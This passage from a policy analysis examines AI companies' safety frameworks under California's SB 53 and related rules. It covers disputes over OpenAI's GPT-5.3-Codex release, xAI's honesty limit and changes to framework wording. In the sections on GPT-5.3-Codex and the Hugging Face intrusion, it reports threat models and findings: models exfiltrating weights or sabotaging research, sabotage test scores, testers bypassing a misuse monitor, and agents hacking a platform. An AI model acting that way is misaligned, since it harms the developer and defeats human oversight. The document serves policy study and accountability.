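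The two studies are consistent, because a company can address a subject and still say almost nothing definite about it. METR counted xAI among the 11 companies that covered security, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI zero for its security measures because it had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR also found nine policies that covered when or how often to test a model. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies at 10 per cent or less for the frequency of their tests, so at least four of METR's nine had committed to almost nothing definite about how often they would test.

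An official checking a framework against SB 53's ten topics would do something close to METR's count, while one applying New York's words "in detail" would have to make a judgement more like SaferAI's.

### Limits of the scores

The ratings assess companies' documents, not their conduct. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The ratings favour a company like that over one that tests thoroughly but publishes little, and outsiders cannot correct for this without seeing the companies' internal records.

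The raters also checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was a good one. A company could score well with a precise threshold set so high that no model would ever reach it, and could earn marks for using outside auditors with little expertise or independence.

The benchmark is demanding because nuclear operators and airlines developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents, while AI developers have had only a few years. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A score of 34 per cent is therefore not a failing grade. Comparisons between companies are more informative than the scores themselves, because they depend less on whether aviation is the right model.

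Even the 54 per cent figure for what the industry can achieve needs some care. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent. G42 scored 90 per cent on several criteria, including its risk committee and its yearly outside audits, so SaferAI's drafting may have raised the figure. Also, 16 of the 65 best marks went to companies outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are nowhere near dangerous gives up little by promising to pause or submit to audits.

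The most important limit of these scores is that most of the documents date from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025, version 2.2, instead of the compliance framework it published in December, because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. OpenAI had not yet written its compliance framework. The scores are therefore a baseline for the voluntary practice that legislators built on, and they do not measure the law's effect. The two compliance frameworks would probably score lower for safeguards because they tie so few to each tier, though Anthropic's might gain marks for covering a wider range of risks.

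### Did frameworks become more specific in 2026?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded companies both before and after SB 53 took effect. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after the law took effect. Each time, a panel of outside experts gave the companies letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. For safety frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's four groups of criteria and some of the same evidence, so the grades are not a fully independent check on SaferAI, though the panel does its own grading.

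| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Two companies' grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. On a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0, the five companies averaged 1.90 in December and 1.94 in the summer. Changes this small mean little, especially since two experts left the panel and one joined between the editions. The largest change in the category was at Alibaba Cloud, which rose from an F to a D- without publishing a framework, apparently because reviewers gave it credit for its safety team.

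The reviewers' comments are more useful than their grades, because a better grade doesn't necessarily mean firmer promises. Anthropic's grade rose even though the same panel criticised it for retreating from its promise to pause. In December the reviewers advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones and told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make theirs measurable. They repeated this advice to all three in the summer. The Future of Life Institute found that the five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that thresholds were still rarely numerical and it was often unclear who had authority to stop a release. One reviewer wrote that for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

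On this evidence, the frameworks cover more than they did before 2026 but are not clearly more specific. The summer index also does not reflect some important changes. OpenAI published its legal document only six days before the evidence cutoff, and xAI removed its numerical limit on lying later that month.

### Whether the law made a difference

Meta's framework is the best evidence that the state laws had an effect. METR's catalogue listed it as covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By summer 2026, reviewers credited Meta with provisions on loss of control, which SB 53 lists among the causes of catastrophe. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, so the Code is less likely to explain the change than it would be for Google or OpenAI. But the EU AI Act still applies to Meta, and Meta may have added loss of control because its newer models made that risk more plausible.

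The summer index praises Google's framework for adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. A reader could easily give SB 53 too much credit for these additions, because Google had started on all three before the bill became law. METR had already found manipulation and misalignment in version 3.0, which Google published before Newsom signed SB 53. When Google announced that version, it also said it would extend its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

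To separate the law's effect from these other influences, a researcher would need something like Bennear's comparison of chemical plants in states with and without planning laws. Companies that probably fall outside the state laws, such as Cohere and the coding start-up Magic, could serve as the comparison group. The Future of Life Institute does not grade them. SaferAI has kept its criteria fixed to compare versions over time, and it updated its ratings in July 2026. But there are only a dozen companies to compare. Those the law covers also have the most capable models and get the most attention from journalists and European regulators, so a rise in their scores would not by itself prove that SB 53 was the cause.

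### Training data

Another California disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day as SB 53. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build their systems, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Companies responded with brief, general statements.

Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 does not require developers to follow what they publish, so fear of breaching their own documents cannot explain why companies describe their training data vaguely. Protecting trade secrets and avoiding copyright lawsuits are more likely reasons. Safety frameworks might therefore stay general even if California stopped fining companies for breaking them, because companies can have other reasons to reveal as little as a law allows.

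The training data law requires only a general "high-level summary," but it lists specific facts the summary must cover, such as whether the data includes copyrighted work, so readers can check whether a company has supplied them. SB 53 requires few such facts, and it does not require companies to say who can refuse to approve a release.

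## The duty to follow one's own framework

California can sue a large frontier developer for violating its published framework, but no court has yet interpreted the duty to follow one. The best guide to how that duty might work is a dispute over a coding model that OpenAI released five weeks after the law took effect.

### The clauses that make a plan binding

The act requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A company fails to implement its framework if it describes an outside testing programme but never sets one up, and fails to comply with it if it runs the programme but skips it for a rushed release. The penalty clause mentions only a failure to comply, but a court would probably decide that never setting up the programme also counts.

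The California Legislature also banned all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. It applies beyond the documents the law requires, so a blog post or a spokesperson's answer to a journalist could break the law.

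For each new frontier model, a large developer must summarise in its transparency report the steps it took to fulfil its framework's requirements. A company that skipped a safeguard has to admit it, leave it out of the report or argue that the framework never required it. Leaving it out could be misleading, so a company that breached its duty to comply could also breach the ban on misleading statements.

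The act makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions have to hold. Suppose a manager misreads a report by outside testers, and the company announces that the testers approved the model. The company believed its statement, but to meet the second condition it would probably have to show that somebody had taken ordinary care to check.

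The exception covers only statements, and the act has no similar exception for breaking the framework. The penalty clause does not mention intent or carelessness. A company that honestly but wrongly believes it has followed its framework could therefore avoid liability for saying so and still be liable for the breach. Its good faith might reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

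As Gallagher notes, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code also require companies to follow their frameworks, but California is the only state where the duty is already in force.

### What the state would have to prove

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. He would have to show that the law covers the company and that the broken promise is in the framework it published to comply. He would also have to show what the promise required and that the company did not keep it. He would not have to show that the breach hurt anyone or made a catastrophe more likely.

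It may be hard to prove that the duty covers a particular model. The duty is to have a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", and usually only the developer knows whether a model used enough compute to count as a frontier model. A company could argue that breaking a promise about a smaller model is not a violation. The Attorney General could reply that the penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the framework, whatever the size of the model.

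The least settled point is how to interpret a framework's promises, because the act has no rule for this. A court could ask what an ordinary reader would take the words to mean, or what the company meant by them. In contract law, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. But courts are also reluctant to punish people under rules that gave no fair warning, which would favour the company. The contract approach seems the better fit, because the company chose the words, could have changed them at any time and published them so that outsiders could rely on them. But a framework is not a contract, and a judge might disagree.

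In a case over a misleading statement, the Attorney General would have to prove that the statement was false or gave a false impression, and that the error was material. The act does not define "material". In other areas of law, the word usually means that the error would have mattered to a reasonable person making a decision. But a framework has several kinds of reader, and an error that matters to a security researcher may not matter to a customer.

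It is also unclear how many violations one failure amounts to. If a company releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it on the market for six months, that could be a single violation or a new one every day. The maximum penalty applies to each violation, so the total could be far higher if violations are counted daily.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long computing tasks with little supervision. It was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The High level covers models that could automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws.

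According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company gave the model a High rating as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one of these, which simulates attacks on a computer network, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor completed 8.

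Fortune (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High-rated model without safeguards in place. OpenAI clearly had safeguards against misuse by outsiders. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran a two-stage monitor on conversations, and required identity checks from people who often used the riskier functions. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for ways around the main monitor and found six that worked on every sample request. OpenAI judged that these did not need to delay the release.

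The dispute was about a different danger, which comes from the model itself. A system that is good at hacking and has goals its developer did not intend could attack the company from inside, for example by copying its weights to an outside computer or sabotaging research. The framework contains safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use by OpenAI's own staff. Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of launching the model without these safeguards.

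OpenAI had anticipated the charge in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It wrote that the wording could give the impression that a High cyber rating was enough to require the safeguards for any internal deployment, but that it had meant to require them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

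| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | A High rating in cybersecurity | A High rating together with long-range autonomy |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex triggered them | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because proxy tests and internal experts found no such autonomy |
| Whether OpenAI had them in place | Apparently not | It had some monitoring, but the framework did not require the full safeguards |

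OpenAI's reading makes technical sense, because a model that can break into a computer but loses track of a plan after an hour is unlikely to escape or to sabotage months of research unnoticed. A careful author could have intended this condition from the start, but several outsiders thought the published wording did not allow it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and argued that OpenAI was blaming the criteria instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. According to Gallagher, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the language was clear.

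### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

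Other findings in the system card are mixed. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the security firm Irregular reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI's own tests indicated that it was well short of a good mid-career research engineer. These findings don't settle the matter, because OpenAI never specified how much autonomy would count.

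OpenAI also used two standards of evidence for the same model. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that ability out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of that ability. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, the safeguards might well have been necessary even on its own reading of the framework. The framework may permit the difference, but a prosecutor would surely ask why the company was more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy, the condition that would have required it to do more.

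Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely deceived people covertly. But when told to sabotage another model in a simple test, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor. This result suggests that OpenAI could no longer rely on the model being too weak to attack the company, though it doesn't show that the model would have done so. If so, the missing safeguards were more than a technicality.

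### How the claim would fare in court

The Attorney General would have little trouble proving what OpenAI did. The company wrote that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, meaning it checks activity afterward and cannot stop harm as it happens. It added that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, in which it would make the case that its safeguards are sufficient. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, OpenAI has largely admitted that it fell short.

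That admission reduces the risk of a different claim, that OpenAI misled readers. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High rating, which could mislead a reader who stopped there. But the explanation comes later in the same document, and a company that publishes doubts about its own wording has a good argument that it acted in good faith. The exception for reasonable statements would probably protect the introduction.

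The paragraph therefore helps OpenAI answer a charge of misleading the public, but it also weakens the company's defense against a charge of breaking its framework. A lawyer might advise another developer to omit such a paragraph, and then the public would know less about the safeguards and the Attorney General would find a breach harder to prove.

OpenAI would have other defences. Its system card gives no figure for training compute, so the state would have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model. The state would also have to show when staff began using the model on a large scale, because the safeguards concern internal use and the duty to comply began only on 1 January 2026. But OpenAI could hardly deny that the Preparedness Framework was the framework the law required, because it published no other until May and without one it would have been breaking the duty to publish.

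The best evidence about the disputed wording is probably in OpenAI's files. If drafts or emails from early 2025 show that its staff always meant to require both conditions, its account of the ambiguity becomes much more believable. If nobody mentioned long-range autonomy as a condition until the model was nearly ready, that account looks like an excuse. The Attorney General could demand those records, but the Midas Project could not.

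OpenAI noticed the problem before the launch and could also have easily avoided the dispute by adding the missing condition to its framework first. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Instead, OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the system card and promised clearer wording in future versions. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because, in his summary, the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

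### What the Attorney General has done

In February, the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws on AI transparency and safety. It would not say whether it was investigating OpenAI.

The same clause came up again after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly put its misalignment safeguards for internal use in place. The defence that its models lacked long-range autonomy would have been weaker by then, since the agents had kept up their attack for about two and a half days.

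Bonta opened a formal investigation into the intrusion and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies complied with California law. Around the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

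California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These allegations closely resemble the two wrongs SB 53 describes, but the caption cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

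The older laws may be easier to use. A nuisance claim depends on the danger a company creates, so the state can win without proving what a disputed sentence in a framework means. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. If the case goes to trial, a judge may have to decide how closely a company must follow its own safety policies, possibly without interpreting the clause written for that purpose.

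### xAI's honesty limit and Google's Deep Think

xAI's framework limited lying to 50 per cent on the MASK benchmark, a much clearer rule than OpenAI's. One week after publishing the framework in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on a computer by itself, as coding models do.

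Nothing in her account suggests that the framework had an exception for coding models. If SB 53 had been in force, the Attorney General could have brought a case with little more than two published numbers, and xAI would have had to defend an exception it had not written down. But the law would not take effect for another four months. A fast coding model may also have been trained with too little compute to count as a frontier model, in which case xAI could have argued that the duty did not apply.

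xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just under the limit. That may be a coincidence. It may also mean that the company adjusted the model until it passed, which would be some evidence that a number in a framework can influence engineers even when the company has already ignored it once.

Google's dispute involved much looser wording. Its framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google published no new risk evaluation with the update.

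When the Midas Project asked why, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the release. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, a document describing a model and its tests. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of an older one.

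Google's second answer is a reasonable defence to a charge of breaking its framework, because the quoted commitment is to evaluate, and Google says it did. The lack of publication matters more to the separate duty to release a transparency report with a new or substantially modified model. The first answer could be riskier. If Deep Think was already running on an unannounced model, the Attorney General might ask whether the spokesperson had misled the public about how Google manages risk. Google could rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the Midas Project's inference is plausible but unproven.

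### Whether vaguer wording would have prevented the charges

The three companies had different problems with their wording. OpenAI had a definite safeguard, but there was a dispute over what triggered it. xAI had a clear limit but claimed an exception that it had not written down. Google's trigger was so general that the company could decide for itself whether an update met it.

OpenAI would almost certainly have avoided this criticism if its framework had been vaguer. Under the legal document it published in May 2026, critics would have had nothing definite to compare with its conduct, because the document attaches no particular safeguard to any tier. Similarly, xAI dropped its numerical limit in June 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether a model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time had passed or failed.

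Google's commitment was loosely worded, but the Midas Project still accused the company of breaking it after a large jump on a public benchmark. The vague wording made the accusation much harder to prove, because nobody can say how large an increase in performance must be to count as "material". Loose wording therefore protects a company better against lawsuits than against bad publicity.

An ambiguous clause protects a company less than a vague one, because it has two or more definite meanings and a court can choose between them. If a judge adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have to apply the safeguards to every High-rated model until it rewrote the clause. A promise to do what is appropriate has no definite meaning for a judge to find. After a dispute like this one, a company can make the clause clearer or make it so vague that it requires nothing, and SB 53 does not penalise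 the second choice.

In each case the company also interpreted its own rule when it had a product ready to sell. OpenAI's intended meaning, xAI's exception for coding and Google's view that an older model's tests were enough all favoured an immediate release. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle how a rule should be read before a model goes on sale. The companies may have been sincere, but people tend to find convenient readings more persuasive, and a rule does little to restrain a launch if the company can interpret it on launch day.

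Courts could reduce this problem by holding a developer to the strictest reasonable reading of an unclear promise, much as they interpret ambiguous contracts against the drafter. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to either amend its framework before the release or apply the safeguards. But the rule, like a heavier fine, would work well only if the law also required a minimum level of detail in frameworks.

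## How frameworks change after publication

A developer that finds a promise inconvenient can rewrite its framework instead of breaking the promise, so the rules on revision determine how long promises last.

### The rules on revision

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, so a single sentence may be enough. A justification that misdescribed the change could still violate the act's ban on misleading statements.

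These rules allow a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version, gives a reason, and still covers the ten topics. It could, for example, raise a threshold tenfold or cut its outside testing by half. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the final act sets no minimum standard either.

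The 30 days run from the modification, so a company can follow a modified framework for a month before the public sees it. The act does not specify which version binds the company during that month. The Attorney General would probably argue that the published version does, because outsiders could not have known of any other.

The New York State Senate's text of the law includes the same yearly review and 30-day deadline, almost word for word. But the duty to describe each topic "in detail" also applies to later versions of a framework, so a company that replaced a precise threshold with a vague one might break New York's law.

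The EU's rules are stricter. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed. Signatories must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss can give them that reason, even if it involved another company's similar model. The assessment must list any times the company failed to follow its framework and explain why. The AI Office also sees each update in full.

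The Code does not forbid weakening either, but it requires a signatory to keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art". That could set a minimum standard, since a company that dropped a safeguard it had been running for a year would find it hard to argue that the safeguard was beyond the state of the art. But the meaning of "state-of-the-art" is open to dispute.

### Measuring what companies leave out

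Readers usually rely on the company's own account, such as a changelog or an announcement, to learn what changed in a framework. Zhu measured how much those accounts leave out by comparing 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers, sentence by sentence, and tracing 710 commitments. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what the company would disclose.

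Zhu coded a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. He coded it as partly announced if the account named the general subject but not the direction or substance, and as silent if the account did not point to the change at all. When Google DeepMind deleted the example "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it announced only that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu coded the deletion as partly announced.

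The silent revision rate comes in a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy between version 2.2 and version 3.0. In its own account of the changes, it fully identified 28, pointed towards 31 and missed 27. It missed 31 per cent on a lenient count, and 67 per cent on a strict count that includes those it only pointed towards.

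| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, Oct 2024 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2, Apr 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, Sept 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version, Feb 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
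| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, Feb 2026 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, Apr 2026 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, Apr 2026 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 187 | 54 | 151 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs all come from xAI, which published no account of any revision, so they have no rate.

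Across all 12 pairs, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share falls to about 48 per cent if the 173 commitments that companies added are counted as changes. The additions do not make up for the lost commitments, but they show that frameworks grew in some places while they loosened in others. Zhu also coded a change as a weakening if it both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Excluding those cases lowers the 75 per cent figure to 70.

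On the strict count, 70 per cent of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were therefore about as likely to point readers to a weakened commitment as to a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear how the weakened one had changed.

Changelog writers may record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences, and Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. He thinks such oversights cannot explain why changelogs omit weakenings more often, and suggests that organisations tend to describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. The evidence for that is modest because the gap is so small on the lenient count.

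Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and still missed 27 changes. The share of changes missed tended to fall as a company listed more separate items, but eight pairs are too few to be sure. Some changes had no account because companies replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Meta did this within two months of publishing its first framework, deleting words so that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. A company that did this today to the framework it publishes to comply with SB 53, without a justification, would probably break that law.

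The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient one. When Zhu rechecked 249 disputed rows, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. He worked alone and wrote the coding rules himself, and Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first round of coding and all the checks. After his recheck, two other Claude models coded a sample. They often disagreed with him about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, but their strict rates were within six percentage points of his. Anthropic and Meta account for 63 per cent of the changes in the table. Nobody has done the same analysis for safety plans in other industries, so it is impossible to say whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

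### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing scaling or delaying releases whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, softened this commitment. If the company could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's changelog.

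On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic removed two firm promises it had kept in earlier versions. One was to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed its stricter security standard before that standard was in place. The other was to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic now promises to delay development "as needed" only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

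Anthropic's duty to wait now applies only if it has a lead. Anthropic decides whether it does, and in a close race it will rarely be able to say so. If a rival builds an equally dangerous model, the duty ends even though the danger to the public has grown.

Anthropic was open about the main change, saying in its announcement that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". Gallagher reports different reasons from two senior figures at the company. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky cited the pressure that firm thresholds had put on the company's testing.

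Karnofsky's argument is the more interesting one because it implies that a weaker promise could produce more honest testing. If a bad result no longer stops the company, its staff have less reason to explain the result away. If he is right, Anthropic should start to report more often that its models have crossed thresholds or that it cannot rule this out, and readers will be able to check this over time. Outside testing could reduce the same pressure on staff while keeping the pause, but it would not have answered Kaplan's argument.

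Critics reply that the change was predictable. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who fund training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts with good intentions comes to behave like any other. Gallagher largely accepts Kaplan's account of the competition, which is why she wants rules that bind every developer.

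The smaller changes got less attention. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its account of the changes. It also used to reassess a model thoroughly once the model did notably better on risk-related tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as computing power. Six months of improvements after training also triggered a reassessment. In its announcement, Anthropic described the new schedule of risk reports but did not mention that it had removed the compute trigger.

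SB 53's revision rule did not apply to these changes, because Anthropic had already written a separate document to comply with the law. The law therefore did not require Anthropic to justify them, although they were the largest retreat by any developer since it took effect.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A new clause says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system rated High or Critical without comparable protection. This is item 11 of 12 in the changelog, so Zhu counts it as announced. OpenAI left two other changes out of the changelog. It dropped its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing, keeping only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It also added a footnote under which versions made from a model below the High threshold, for example by fine-tuning,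 will ordinarily need no extra safeguards.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the clause. If a rival's unprotected model already gives an attacker the same help, OpenAI's safeguards may protect nobody and send customers to the less careful company. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is only roughly as good, or available to fewer people. The framework's High threshold would not settle such a case, because two models can both meet it and still differ greatly in what they let an attacker do.

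The clause also lets a company reduce its safeguards without triggering the law's revision rule. A company that deletes a safeguard from its framework has to publish the new text and justify it, but one whose framework already permits the reduction has nothing to revise. From January to May 2026, the Preparedness Framework was the only document OpenAI had that could satisfy SB 53. If a competitor had released an unprotected High model in those months, OpenAI could have cut its own safeguards and still argued that it was following its framework. At most, it would have had to describe the steps it did take in its next transparency report.

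Google DeepMind made a similar change five months after OpenAI. Version 3.0 of its framework added a provision that lets the company consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

### Whether legal force causes weakening

Companies have a motive to weaken a promise once a state can fine them for breaking it. They might also weaken it because rivals are moving faster or because experience has shown that it was a bad promise. The dates of the changes rule out some of these explanations.

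| Date | Revision | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic softens its pledge to pause | Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two weeks earlier |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | SB 53 pending, with no duty yet to publish safety protocols; EU Code unfinished |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind drops "2x" and adds its clause on competitors | EU duties seven weeks old; SB 53 a week from signature |
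| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops the pledge to pause | SB 53 in force, but for a different Anthropic document |
| Feb 2026 | Microsoft cuts its reviews from twice a year to once | SB 53 and the EU duties in force |
| June 2026 | xAI removes its numerical limit on lying | SB 53 in force; EU fines possible from August |

Companies were weakening frameworks well before any law could punish a breach. By Zhu's figures, 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them in revisions published before 2026, compared with 72 per cent in later revisions. Excluding Anthropic, whose version 3.0 dominates the later group, the share fell from 76 per cent to 60. If fear of enforcement were the main cause, the share should have risen.

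These comparisons are weak evidence because there were only six revisions in each period, and different companies revised in each. A developer that expected a law in 2026 could have loosened its framework in 2025, so a change made before fines were possible could still have been made to avoid them. A later change could instead be a response to competition, which was also growing. The best available comparison is Naver, a South Korean company that probably falls outside the American laws. In July 2026 it gave up its goals of evaluating its systems every quarter and after every sixfold rise in performance. Eleven of its 15 changes to existing commitments weakened them, about the same proportion as for the other developers. But Naver is only one company, and South Korea has its own AI law.

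The wording of the changes is better evidence than their dates of why companies made them. A company responding to competition would loosen what it must do after a bad test result and mention its rivals in the new text. The clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks fit this pattern, as does Anthropic's new condition about its lead over rivals, so competition is the best explanation for the most important retreats.

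If companies revise their frameworks because they have learned more about the technology, the changes should mainly be to tests and thresholds, and should sometimes make them stricter or more exact. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 looks most like this, with ten commitments strengthened and six weakened. Technical learning is a poor explanation for deleting the "2x" figure, since a company that understood the danger better should have offered a better number. It could explain some of the other weakened or deleted commitments, because companies wrote their first frameworks before they had run many of the tests.

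Fear of liability should make companies' wording vaguer, mostly in legally binding documents. xAI's deletion of its limit on lying fits that pattern. Microsoft is the only company here that has cited the law as its reason for a change, which was a new review timetable. Liability probably explains why companies wrote such cautious separate documents better than it explains the changes to their voluntary ones. The laws have not caused most of the weakening so far, but they have not visibly done anything to stop it.

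### Listing every change

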